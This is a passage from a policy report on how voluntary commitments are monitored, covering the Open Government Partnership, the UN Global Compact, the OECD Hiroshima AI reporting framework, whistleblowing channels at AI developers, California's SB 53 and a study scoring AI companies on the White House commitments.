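The partnership's Independent Reporting Mechanism reviews the plan's design early on. At the end, it uses documents and interviews to rate each commitment on completion and early results. The completion rating measures compliance and runs from "not started" through "limited" and "substantial" to "complete", with a separate label for cases where there is no evidence. The rating for early results comes closer to measuring whether the commitment was worth making. It can be "no notable results", "moderate" or "significant", and a change counts as significant only if it looks likely to last.

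The American plan for 2022 to 2024 had 36 commitments. According to the Open Government Partnership's *Results Report* (2025), 12 of them were too vague to verify as the White House first wrote them. In September 2023, nine months into the plan, the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing, opened a secretariat with a budget of $1 million a year. Its staff split the commitments into 70 smaller ones and looked for the official responsible for each. They had inherited very few names, and often had to tell officials about commitments those officials were supposed to be leading. They then asked for progress updates every six months.

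### One commitment, from plan to verdict

In commitment US0130, the U.S. government promised to carry out parts of a national strategy against corruption. The General Services Administration's *Open Government action plan*, the government's public tracker, divides the commitment in two and names a lead agency for each half.

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury, was responsible for the first half. The Treasury was "continuing to build" a database of beneficial owners, the real people who own or control companies, and would issue further rules under the Corporate Transparency Act. Any ongoing work on the database would satisfy the promise to continue building it. The Act already required much of this, so the commitment was only partly voluntary.

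The tracker's last update gives the status as "in progress". It reports over 6 million filings from an estimated 30 million affected companies, which is useful because it shows how much was left to do. It also reports more than 170 conferences, webinars and other events, a measure of effort. For the second half of the commitment, working with other countries against illicit finance, the evidence included a delegation to a conference in Vilnius and several White House fact sheets about the government's own achievements.

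The Mechanism rated US0130 "substantial" for completion and "moderate" for results, because neither half was finished by December 2024. This was close to the government's own report. Three months later, the new administration said it would stop enforcing some of the ownership rules, and the Treasury bureau has since said it expects to delete American companies' information from the register. The completion rating is still "substantial" because it covers the position at the end of 2024, so quoting it without the date is misleading.

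The Mechanism's review made more difference on other commitments. In August 2024 the secretariat reported that all seven parts of a commitment on fairer data were complete. The Mechanism found that some were still under way and marked the commitment down to "substantial". It was more lenient about public access to federally funded research, rating that commitment "complete" even though its assessors wrote that the milestones were too unclear to judge completion objectively.

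### What the completion rates count

The Mechanism rated 31 of the 36 American commitments (86%) complete or substantially complete. Across the whole partnership, the figure was 60% of the 3,055 commitments assessed by June 2024, according to the Open Government Partnership's *OGP Data Dashboard*. But 22 of the American commitments had moderate results and none had significant ones, whereas the dashboard shows that 23% of 2,537 commitments made government significantly more open.

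The Open Government Partnership's *United States Action Plan Review 2022–2024* (2024) had already pointed to the likely reason. Many of the commitments were part of work already in progress, or the law already required them. A few of the ratings show how loosely completion and results can be connected:

| Commitment | Completion | Early results | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give researchers a standard way to request confidential federal data | Complete | None notable | The government had finished the work before it adopted the plan |
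| Publish two more kinds of waiver from "Made in America" buying rules | Substantial | None notable | One kind went online and the other did not |
| Build a database of police misconduct | Complete | Moderate | Federal agencies used it in hiring, but the public could not see it; a new president revoked the order behind it in January 2025 |
| Hold a public prize competition about future challenges | Limited | None notable | Officials sketched a design and dropped it for lack of interest |

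A government can therefore get a high completion rate by promising what it has already done. A secretariat that publishes only completion rates will encourage this.

The partnership-wide 60% counts both "substantial" and "complete" commitments, and in the American plan 13 of the 31 successes were only substantial. It also leaves out commitments that nobody has assessed. The partnership had 5,507 commitments on record in June 2024, so the Mechanism had found about a third of them to be substantially or fully complete. Some of the rest were still running, but there is no good reason to assume that the unassessed ones went as well as the assessed ones.

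Wording seems to matter a good deal. Of the 24 American commitments that were verifiable as first written, 23 ended up complete or substantially complete, compared with only eight of the twelve that were not. The Open Government Partnership's *When More Is More* (2018) found, on a much larger scale, that a commitment's design strongly predicts whether it will have early results. This doesn't prove that better wording causes better performance, because officials may write vaguely about things they don't much intend to do. The eight successes are also a little doubtful, because the General Services Administration clarified the vague commitments after the plan had begun, so the government was partly judged against tests it had written itself.

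### Members who leave

In March 2025, American civil society groups asked the Open Government Partnership to place the United States under review. *Coalition asks Open Government Partnership to place the U.S. government under review* (E Pluribus Unum, 2025) reports that the steering committee declined, citing a lack of precedent. E Pluribus Unum's founder was one of the petitioners. A separate inquiry was still open in October. On 15 January 2026, the U.S. General Services Administration (2026), which had run the secretariat, wrote to withdraw the country immediately.

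The partnership has used its powers against a smaller member. In April 2026 the Open Government Partnership announced the permanent suspension of Georgia.

By then much of the American evidence had gone offline, including the environmental justice scorecards, the portal that collected agencies' plans for opening up research, and the papers of an advisory committee on open government. The Mechanism's report describes all of these and cites archived copies of several. An organisation that controls the only record of its promises can remove it, so a central list is most useful when the secretariat keeps its own copies.

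### The UN Global Compact

The UN Global Compact asks companies to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. It had more than 20,000 member companies in 2025, far too many to assess one by one the way the Mechanism assesses governments. Instead, each company must publish an annual report, the Communication on Progress, which includes a standardised statement of continued support from the chief executive. The Compact's *Policy on Communication on Progress* (2025) gives accountability as one of its aims.

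The UN Global Compact removes companies that don't file their reports. According to CSRwire, a company that missed one deadline was at first labelled "non-communicating" on the website, and after missing a second it became "inactive". A year later the Compact took it off the list. The first removals, in January 2008, affected 394 companies. According to Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*, the Compact expelled 372 in the second half of that year, about a tenth of those due to report then. Under the Compact's *Delisting and Rejoining Policy* (2024), a delisted company loses the right to use the Compact's name and logo and may forfeit money it has paid in.

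By April 2026 the UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* page counted 19,155 removals, not far short of the number of companies that belong. (In August 2024 the total was 16,095. That page described them all as failures to report, while the later total covers every reason for delisting, so the difference between the two is not a count of companies that fell silent.)

Those are large numbers for a voluntary scheme, and they show that the deadline is enforced. They are very weak evidence of how companies treat their workers or their rivers. A company that breaks the labour principle can file on time as easily as one that keeps it, so a filed report is little evidence of compliance. A missing report is also ambiguous, because the company may have something to hide, may have gone out of business, or may have lost the one person who wrote the report.

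The rule still stops companies from displaying the logo for years while doing nothing, and it produces a yearly public statement that a union or journalist can later compare with what the company did.

### The Hiroshima reports on AI

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It sets out eleven actions, including finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The G7 then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, for a way to monitor whether companies were applying it. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire called the Hiroshima reporting framework, after the summit where the process began.

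The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions in seven groups. Companies report, for example, how they test a model before moving it beyond development, how often they review their security measures, and whether they have a programme for detecting insider threats. At the end, the company ticks a box to confirm that its answers are truthful to the best of its knowledge. A company that has a written insider-threat programme but doesn't carry it out could answer yes and tick the box without clearly lying.

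*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on the first 24 reports, a survey of people who work on AI, and interviews with some of them. It found that filing helped companies internally by making them settle who was responsible for what and showing them gaps in their policies. The reports were less useful to outsiders. They ran from 9 to 60 pages, and an annex from Brookings (2026) lists Anthropic's at 10, Google's at 28 and OpenAI's at 30. Thirteen organisations described organisation-wide practices and ten mixed these with details of particular models, so readers comparing two reports were often looking at different kinds of information.

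Most answers were also hard to verify. Companies seldom separated what they were doing from what they planned to do, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which asked whether a company did something but not exactly what it did. They also noticed that developers under heavy public scrutiny could give less detail in the report itself and point to their own published documents instead. If a company later edits a page it has linked to, its old answer changes too, and readers can no longer compare one year with the next.

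The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that staff check that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but do not assess the substance of its report. The pilot's terms let the OECD ask privately for supporting information and remove an organisation whose conduct does not match its report. However, someone would first have to discover the mismatch, and the staff's routine checks do not include looking for one.

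### The 2026 round

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It has more closed questions and gives different sets of questions to model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI, according to Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*. Both changes should make the reports easier to compare. But answers to closed questions are no better verified than written answers, and they may look more authoritative than they should.

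By 30 November the OECD had published 35 reports in the new round, up from 25 in the first. The organisations that filed include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere and, it appears, Google, as well as the Paris transport operator and a preparatory school in Korea. Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the Joint Commitment but are not on the list. Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first round filed again.

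When version 2.0 came out, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete a report. Six months later, only about twenty of them were on the list of organisations that had reported, and Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI were among those missing. It is hard to call the missing organisations late, because the OECD accepts reports on a rolling basis and encouraged, but did not require, organisations to file by 1 September, in time for its next analysis. The pilot required a report at least every twelve months, but the launch notice only invites organisations to update theirs annually. Without a firm date after which organisations are in default, the OECD cannot chase them as the Compact chases its members.

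### Pledges with no secretariat

The White House and Seoul pledges had even less than this. Neither created a body to monitor them, so outsiders have had to do a secretariat's work without its authority, and they cannot require companies to reply. Wang and colleagues produced what amounts to the missing form two years after the first companies had signed, and METR keeps the list of companies that have published a framework.

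The government task force that agreed deadlines for the Joint Commitment in December 2026 has taken on a small part of the job. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with more than 150 partner organisations, may take on another part. In July 2026 it announced a Global AI Progress Hub, which is meant to track actions that come out of international summits and should be open to the public from spring 2027. Organisations will document their own actions there, and a separate annual report is meant to assess the field independently. The hub's value will depend on whether anyone checks each entry before it is added.

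A small secretariat would have helped with the earlier pledges. It could have recorded which company signed which version of the White House text, sent every signatory the same questions, and published the names of the Seoul signatories that had no framework when the Paris summit opened. None of this requires access to confidential information.

Copying the Independent Reporting Mechanism would be harder. Its assessors could judge the American plan largely from outside because so much of what the government had promised was public, such as publishing a rule or opening a website. An AI developer's promises about insider threats or protecting model weights concern what happens inside the company, so an official who asks whether they were kept has nothing to check the answer against. Better forms and firmer deadlines would produce more answers but wouldn't make them more believable.

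The secretariat does not need to see the evidence itself if it records whether someone else has. Bogen and colleagues recommend that each report state which parts an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was, when they checked, and what they found. Readers could then tell which claims someone has tested and which rest on the company's word, and customers and governments could ask about the parts with no recorded audit.

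## How trust inside an organisation affects what monitoring finds

Staff usually know about a breach before anyone else, because they do the work that the company promised. For example, an engineer at an AI company might notice that a colleague has lent someone a password, which no secretariat can see. Much of a company's monitoring therefore depends on whether staff report what they know.

Suppose an assistant in one of the bakery chain's eighty shops sees the manager tip the unsold bread into a skip. A useful report has to get through six steps:

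1. The assistant notices the breach, which means knowing that the chain promised the bread to the shelter.
2. The assistant decides that it is safe to speak.
3. The assistant finds a way to report that doesn't go through the manager.
4. Someone other than the manager investigates.
5. Head office acts on what the investigator finds.
6. The assistant hears what happened.

If each of the first five steps works nine times in ten, and the steps fail independently, head office acts on about 59% of such breaches. If each works eight times in ten, it acts on about 33%. The sixth step comes too late to affect how this breach is handled, but an assistant who never hears back may not report the next one.

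Fear is an obstacle at the second step, but IZA World of Labor, which summarises economic research, notes that staff also hesitate for moral reasons. Telling on a colleague can feel disloyal. The fear has some basis. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for better protection of insiders at AI companies, cites two figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Whistleblowers had reported inside the company first in 75% of successful cases in 2021, and in 95% of the retaliation cases that the regulator documented.

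The 95% figure partly reflects the fact that most people report internally first. Suppose 100 people report wrongdoing, 75 of them internally first, and 20 suffer retaliation. If 19 of those 20 are internal reporters, about 25% of internal reporters suffered retaliation, roughly six times the 4% rate among the others. The comparison is only rough because the two percentages describe different groups of people, but a gap is to be expected, since an employer can punish only the reporters it knows about.

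Speaking up can also cost money. Americans who sued under the False Claims Act, which rewards people who expose fraud against the government, later earned about 8.6%, or $6,500, less a year. They could expect a reward of about $140,000. An engineer who reports that a company has broken a voluntary promise can usually expect no reward.

The third step fails surprisingly often. Soltes (2020) tested companies' reporting hotlines and found obstacles including disconnected phone numbers, bounced emails and web links to the wrong page. In one case, the person who answered didn't know it was the whistleblowing line.

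### What a quiet hotline means

A board that receives three reports in a year has to work out whether staff had little to report or were afraid to report problems.

The largest body of evidence comes from NAVEX Global, a company that runs reporting systems for other companies. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports from these systems at more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data included the type of each report and what management did with it, but not names or the text that staff had written. Personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of reports, business integrity matters, including bribery and false records, 15.7%, and safety at work 8.1%. Only 0.7% were about accounting, although American law required listed companies to set up these systems for accounting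 complaints.

Stubben and Welch then found that companies with more hotline reports later faced fewer lawsuits and fines, and paid smaller amounts. This suggests that a busy hotline mainly helps managers deal with trouble early. If it were mainly a sign of trouble, these companies should have faced more lawsuits and fines.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an earlier version of Stubben and Welch's study, which covered more than 900 companies. It compares companies one standard deviation apart in how actively they used their internal whistleblowing systems, roughly the gap between an average company and one more active than five in six. Over the next year, the more active company had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. Stubben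 and Welch found no sign that active systems led to more complaints to regulators, a common worry among managers.

These correlations don't establish that installing a hotline prevents lawsuits, because well-run companies may simply have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits. Companies with weak governance did use their systems less, as did companies whose accounts showed more signs of manipulation. The study does give good reason to doubt that a rise in reports means a company is getting worse, and a manager who meets a target for reducing reports could easily do harm.

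The reasoning about strict and lenient checkers also applies when staff report nothing. Suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that a company is keeping a promise, and that staff never raise a false alarm. If staff would report a breach 80% of the time, hearing nothing raises the reader's confidence to 83%. If they would report it only 10% of the time, it rises to 53%. The absence of reports is therefore strong evidence only if staff are likely to report a breach, so a company that wants credit for having no reports needs evidence that its staff are willing to make them. Anonymous surveys could supply some, as could a steady flow of reports about smaller matters.

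### What people do when someone is watching

A company could try watching work directly instead of relying on staff reports. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a mobile phone factory in southern China with 14,000 workers, where managers had done this about as thoroughly as possible. The floor was open for hundreds of metres, hat colours showed rank, and whiteboards at the end of each line showed hourly output.

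Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary recruits, and only three senior managers knew who they were. Their new colleagues taught them two ways of doing many of the jobs, the official method for when a manager or customer was near and a quicker one for the rest of the time. On one line, the student counted 17 people at 13 stations that were supposed to have one person each. On another, a supervisor led the extra workers to a rest area until an important visitor had gone. When a customer came, workers told one another to put on both gloves. One student suspected that the worker who filled in the whiteboard wrote the target, 240, every hour without looking at the count.

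Managers could see the floor very well, but much of what they saw was an act workers put on for them. The coloured hats made this worse, because workers could spot a manager from far away. The suggestion boxes on every line stayed empty. Workers told the students that explaining a better method to management took more effort than hiding it, and that managers would ask for data the workers didn't have.

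Bernstein returned to run an experiment. One of the workers had remarked that they would get far more done behind a curtain, so the factory hung curtains around two of the 16 lines for five months. Each line had a day and a night shift, so four groups worked behind curtains and 28 did not. Before the change, the curtained groups produced an average of 216 working devices an hour and the others 219. Afterwards the curtained groups averaged 240 and the others 218. Adjusted for the small drop in the other groups, the gain was about 25 devices an hour, or 12%. Estimates that track each line hour by hour are lower, at about 15 devices.

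The result is unlikely to reflect the extra effort people sometimes make just because they know a researcher is studying them. Output also rose on the night shift, whose workers thought the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing.

The experiment measured output rather than compliance, which limits its relevance to safety. Most of the methods workers hid helped production, but an engineer who skips a test of a dangerous ability also speeds up work, and that shouldn't be hidden. The first part of the study has a more useful lesson for monitoring, which is that an inspection everyone expects will find people following the rules whether or not they normally do. Even a stern inspector can therefore miss routine violations. The curtain kept workers from being watched, but it didn't end monitoring, because engineers still tracked each line's output electronically.

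Watching people can also change how much they want to help. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) describes a laboratory test of this. One player chose how much to give up to benefit a second player, who could first set a small minimum or leave the choice free. Many gave less when the second player set a minimum, apparently because they took it as a sign of distrust.

A later experiment tried something similar with 693 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short online jobs. They earned a dollar for extracting information from 20 sports photographs and could skip any they declared unreadable. In a second round, some learned that they would lose their pay if they skipped more than eight. The number of correct answers they gave fell by 5.5% compared with workers who had no limit. It fell by 8.7% among those who had put in the most time before the rule, and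 by 20.5% on the hardest third of the photographs. The researchers deliberately chose a rule that lazy workers could evade by typing nonsense, so the experiment measured the effect of workers' resentment but not the extra effort that a better rule might have produced.

Nagin and colleagues (2002) found that most workers did less when their employer relaxed its monitoring, and Pierce and colleagues (2015) found that monitoring reduced employee theft. Belot and Schröder (2016) found that monitoring improved the part of a job being observed but worsened the rest.

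These results conflict less than they seem to. Monitoring works well where a breach leaves a trace that the person can't hide, such as missing stock or an entry in an access log. It works badly where people control what the observer sees, or where the job depends on effort that nobody can measure. An AI developer should probably log every access to its model weights and accept some complaints. But it can't log whether a researcher tried hard to find a model's dangerous abilities or only ran the standard test. It has to rely on the researcher's goodwill, and on colleagues who will say so if the test was poor.

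### Why a company may prefer not to know

The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen showed in 1994 why a company might not want to find its own breaches. Where the law punishes a company for its employees' offences, monitoring prevents some offences but makes the authorities more likely to learn of the rest, because the company now has records that a court can demand and staff who can testify. If the second effect is larger, a company that monitors pays more in penalties than one that does not.

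Suppose a company commits 10 breaches a year, the authorities punish 10% of them, and each penalty costs 1 unit. Its expected penalties are 10 × 0.10 × 1 = 1 unit. The company then starts monitoring, which prevents four of the breaches but creates records that raise the chance of punishment for each of the remaining six to 40%. Its expected penalties are now 6 × 0.40 × 1 = 2.4 units, more than double the original amount.

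If the authorities reduce the penalty to a fraction f of the full amount for companies that monitor, the company's bill with monitoring becomes 2.4 × f. This is less than the 1 it would pay without monitoring only if f is below about 42%, and f would have to be lower still to cover the cost of the monitoring. The discount also has to be limited to companies that monitor. If the authorities halved everyone's penalties, the company would pay 1.2 with monitoring and 0.5 without it, so it would still save money by not monitoring.

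Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, similarly describe Arlen's remedy as basing a company's fine on how hard it monitored. They also illustrate how much the authorities depend on companies to monitor themselves. Occidental Petroleum had to check 140,000 points for leaks to comply with environmental law at its Texas sites, which no regulator could do. Yet in several well-known cases, companies reported pollution that regulators might never have found and received significant fines for it.

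The US Environmental Protection Agency responded in 1995 with a leniency policy. Its fines have two parts, one for the gravity of the offence and one that takes back whatever the company saved by offending. A company that finds a violation through systematic audits doesn't pay the gravity part if it reports the violation within 21 days, corrects it within 60, prevents a recurrence and cooperates. If it meets those conditions but found the violation some other way, it gets 75% off the gravity part. Either way, it still has to pay back what it saved. Repeated violations don't qualify, nor do those that caused or might cause serious harm.

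Such a policy requires the company to report what it finds as well as monitor. If gravity makes up 70% of the full penalty in the example, a company that confesses pays 0.3 units for each breach. If it finds and reports all six breaches, it pays 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 units. That is less than the 2.4 units it would expect to pay if it monitored and kept quiet, so a company that already monitors should confess. But it is more than the 1 unit it would pay if it had never monitored. Monitoring and confessing would be the cheapest course only if the penalty for a confessed breach fell below about 17% of the full amount.

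Several American states instead let companies keep their audit documents out of court. In the example, this would bring the 40% chance of punishment back down, which helps the company, but it would also hide the best evidence from anyone who wants to verify a commitment.

### Whether leniency works, and how companies can abuse it

One objection to leniency is that a company that can count on forgiveness has less reason to prevent offences. The agency's conditions are a reasonable answer to the simplest version of this objection, because a company can't keep the money it saved through a breach or get leniency for the same offence every year.

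Companies can also abuse a leniency policy more subtly, by confessing to minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared 137 cases under the agency's leniency policy, covering about 3,400 violations, with its ordinary cases from 1994 to 1999. Failures of reporting and record-keeping made up 91.5% of the violations that companies disclosed but only 17% of those that the agency found. The fines before any discount also suggested that the disclosed violations were less serious. In one batch of 600 violations that the agency publicised, 511 came from a telephone company's failure to notify the authorities of batteries containing acid.

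The policy accounts for some of this imbalance because it excludes violations that cause serious harm. But the agency was citing the number of disclosures as a measure of success, even though a company can make many disclosures about something as minor as a cupboard full of batteries.

Trivial disclosures would matter less if the companies making them were also cleaning up. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better and pollute less. This improvement suggests that regulators were right to shift their attention away from these companies. But Toffel and Short's earlier working paper found strong evidence of fewer accidental toxic releases only among facilities with clean records, and no such evidence among those with a history of problems.

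Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) found that audits had no significant effect on long-term compliance with the waste law among producers of hazardous waste in Michigan. They studied audits rather than disclosure, in one state and under one law, so their result doesn't contradict Toffel and Short's, but it weakens the case that self-inspection improves companies in general.

These findings suggest that a company's admission of a lapse is better evidence about the company than about the size of its problems. It is reasonable to think slightly better of a company with a good record when it admits a small lapse, but the evidence gives little reason to relax scrutiny of a company with a bad record that does the same. A regulator that did so would be rewarding the company for choosing carefully what to admit. Most of the lapses that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 were small.

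Rewarding companies for reporting their own breaches is harder with voluntary commitments, because there is often no fine to reduce. The penalty is mostly bad publicity, which no single authority controls. Journalists and rating organisations could treat a breach more gently if the company reported it than if someone else exposed it. If they treat both alike, an AI developer faces the same incentives as the company in the example.

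### Anthropic's reporting policy, step by step

In December 2025 Anthropic published its policy for staff who suspect the company is breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic was the second major AI developer to publish such a policy, after OpenAI, and according to AIWI the first to do so without pressure from a scandal or a regulator.

The policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy only. Other policies, which Anthropic had not published, deal with law-breaking and other misconduct, and AIWI found the relation between them confusing. Anthropic also lists an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety suggestions. Someone with a worry therefore has to classify it before reporting it, which is hard to do with half the facts. An employee also has to know which version of the commitment applied on the day in question. (Anthropic's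 *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.)

Employees and board members can use the channel. Research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models seem to be covered too, but AIWI wanted the exact scope clarified. The scope has mattered more since METR's staff began working inside the company in October 2026, because they may see things that employees have stopped noticing.

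Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, whose records Stubben and Welch studied. An early version of the process sounds easy to use, based on an employee's public description. The link worked from a personal device and even for someone who had left the company. The reporter could upload documents, and received a password to log back in, answer questions and read replies. This let the investigator question the reporter, which is often impossible with anonymous reports.

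The report then goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if it concerns that officer's own conduct. This is the weakest step because the officer also approves training and releases, so a serious allegation will often concern one of the officer's own decisions, even if it doesn't accuse the officer of anything. An employee who thinks a model was released with inadequate tests would be complaining to the person who approved the release. The president is further removed from these decisions, but is still an executive with a large interest in the company's success. A director with no management role would be a better recipient for reports about releases.

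On retaliation, the policy states that Anthropic regards raising these concerns internally as legally protected. AIWI asked which law this view is based on. The question matters because whistleblowing laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and breaking a voluntary promise is often legal.

Anthropic has also committed to checking that it follows the policy, through continuing monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI welcomed this as a first among the leading AI developers, but noted that Anthropic gave no details of what it would measure. AIWI would like companies to publish the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were. Anthropic has informally given METR some information about use of the system. Regular figures would be more useful, provided that readers keep Stubben and Welch's work in mind and don't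 treat a rise in reports as a scandal. The share of anonymous reports may be the most informative figure, since people who trust a company are more willing to sign their names.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after critics objected that its agreements required staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI denied that its policy had ever barred such disclosures. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes the policy as general, with few specific protections. OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff without giving a reason, and they may then lose valuable future payouts. Reports also go through the legal team, which would have to defend the company if the matter went further. So the first reader at both companies has another job that a report could make harder, which is approving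 releases at Anthropic and limiting the company's liability at OpenAI.

If the New York Times account is right, OpenAI staff noticed the problem before the Hugging Face break-in, dared to speak up and reached the top of the company, but the company did not act on their warnings. Its hotline probably had little to do with that failure. Anonymity would not have helped, but a rule that unresolved warnings go to the board after a fixed number of days might have.

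Google DeepMind and Meta had published nothing or only fragments of their policies by December 2025, according to AIWI. Staff may have full versions, but outsiders can't read or assess them. The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of its executives, so an employee who wanted to stop one might not know whom to convince.

A good whistleblowing policy can achieve little by itself. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute rated the quality of Meta's policy as reasonable, but judged that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Such an agreement forbids someone, often an employee leaving with a severance payment, to criticise the company.

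The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, who published a critical memoir in March 2025. Meta called the book false and defamatory and went to arbitration, where an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it. The order was based on her severance agreement and did not settle whether the book was accurate. She testified to a Senate subcommittee in April.

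The memoir was not mainly about AI safety, and a company is entitled to object to claims it thinks are false. But its current staff will have followed the case. An employee deciding whether to report something learns more from what happened to the last critic than from a policy document, and is unlikely to distinguish carefully between a memoir and an internal complaint.

### What California's SB 53 adds

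SB 53, the California law that requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, also protects some employees who report problems. It forbids developers of frontier models to punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what they report, but doesn't have to be right. The law also forbids rules and contracts that would prevent such a report.

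An employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. If the employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and any action taken. At least every quarter, they must also present the reports and responses to officers and directors, except those a report accuses. These two duties cover the steps on which company policies are vaguest. If OpenAI's staff had sent their warnings through such a channel, the directors should have seen them within about three months.

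The protection is narrower than it first appears. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher plainly qualifies. A contractor, or a salesperson who overhears something alarming at lunch, does not. (California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report law-breaking.)

Whether the law covers a voluntary commitment depends on which document the company put it in. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes under the law, so breaking that framework is a violation that staff can report. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a separate document, so an employee who reports a breach of that policy alone, with no apparent catastrophic danger, may be protected only by the company's promise not to retaliate.

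SB 53 also does not protect people who go to the press. If executives ignore a safety researcher's warning about catastrophic risk, the law protects the researcher for taking it to the attorney general, but not for giving the same documents to a newspaper.

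## Scoring AI developers from public evidence

Several groups have scored how well AI developers keep their promises by using what the developers publish, because outsiders can't read their access logs or the reports their staff file. The method is cheap and needs nobody's permission, but it relies mostly on evidence the companies write themselves.

The most detailed attempt is the study in which Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments.

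### From eight promises to 480 answers

Wang and colleagues first turned the eight commitments into thirty indicators, which are narrow yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the White House text. The commitment to protect model weights became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. The commitment to report publicly became seven indicators.

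Wang and colleagues answered thirty questions about each of sixteen companies. They collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, safety policies and similar documents. They then used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to look for anything else the company had done since the start of 2023 that might be relevant to each question, and read the pages it found. They counted only what the company itself had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, which ruled out news reports, leaks and other people's tests. If a question concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1.

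Two of the four authors then answered all 480 questions separately, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and all four authors discussed the rest until they settled on an answer. Wang and colleagues call the 75.6% substantial agreement, which is a little generous. Two people who said yes at random to about half the questions would agree about half the time, so this is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements largely to the vague wording of the commitments and the varying detail in the companies' documents. They wrote more specific criteria for each question as disagreements came up.

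They also published every final answer with its reason and source, so a reader who thinks an answer is wrong can check the reasoning, which is unusual for a scorecard.

### The results

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 yeses out of 30 (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%). The average score was 52% or 53%, depending on the version of the paper.

Anthropic got 24 yeses, Google 23 and Microsoft 22, so one answer separates each of the top four from the next. The two scorers initially disagreed on about seven answers per company, so the order of those four means very little. The text of one version puts Microsoft level with OpenAI at 83%, but its table gives Microsoft 73%. The gap between the top four and Apple is far too wide to be explained by scorer disagreement.

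The averages for each commitment are more informative than the ranking:

| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publish what models can and cannot do | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Build AI that helps with society's problems | 3 | 35% |
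| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues scored Palantir, a company that sells data software, in two ways. To their knowledge, Palantir does not develop frontier models, so it has few weights of its own to protect. In their detailed scores, they give it full marks for that commitment by default, which makes the average 23% and leaves ten companies with zero. The 17% average in the abstract and the statement that eleven companies scored zero both count Palantir as a zero.

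The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Some of that gap comes from membership itself, because Wang and colleagues accepted it as evidence for two of the questions about sharing information. Together, those questions are worth less than seven percentage points, so most of the 33-point gap has another cause. The forum's members are mostly large companies that build the most advanced models, and the commitments fitted such companies best.

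### One question, from wording to score

In the White House text, companies promise a "robust insider threat detection program" that matches the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues turned this into a yes-or-no question about whether the company implements an insider threat detection programme for its models or AI services. Their criterion understandably leaves out "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets, since no outsider could judge either from a website, but this makes it easier to meet than the original promise.

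Anthropic earned the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicates that the company has an insider risk programme. Palantir received the point by default, and the other fourteen companies scored zero.

The zeros for Nvidia and Salesforce are odd because both companies provide insider threat detection to their customers. Neither had clearly stated that it used such a programme to protect its own AI systems, but perhaps both do and did not think to mention it.

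Anthropic's point is also weaker than it looks because it rests on a statement in the company's own policy, which is poor evidence of how well the programme works.

### What a zero means

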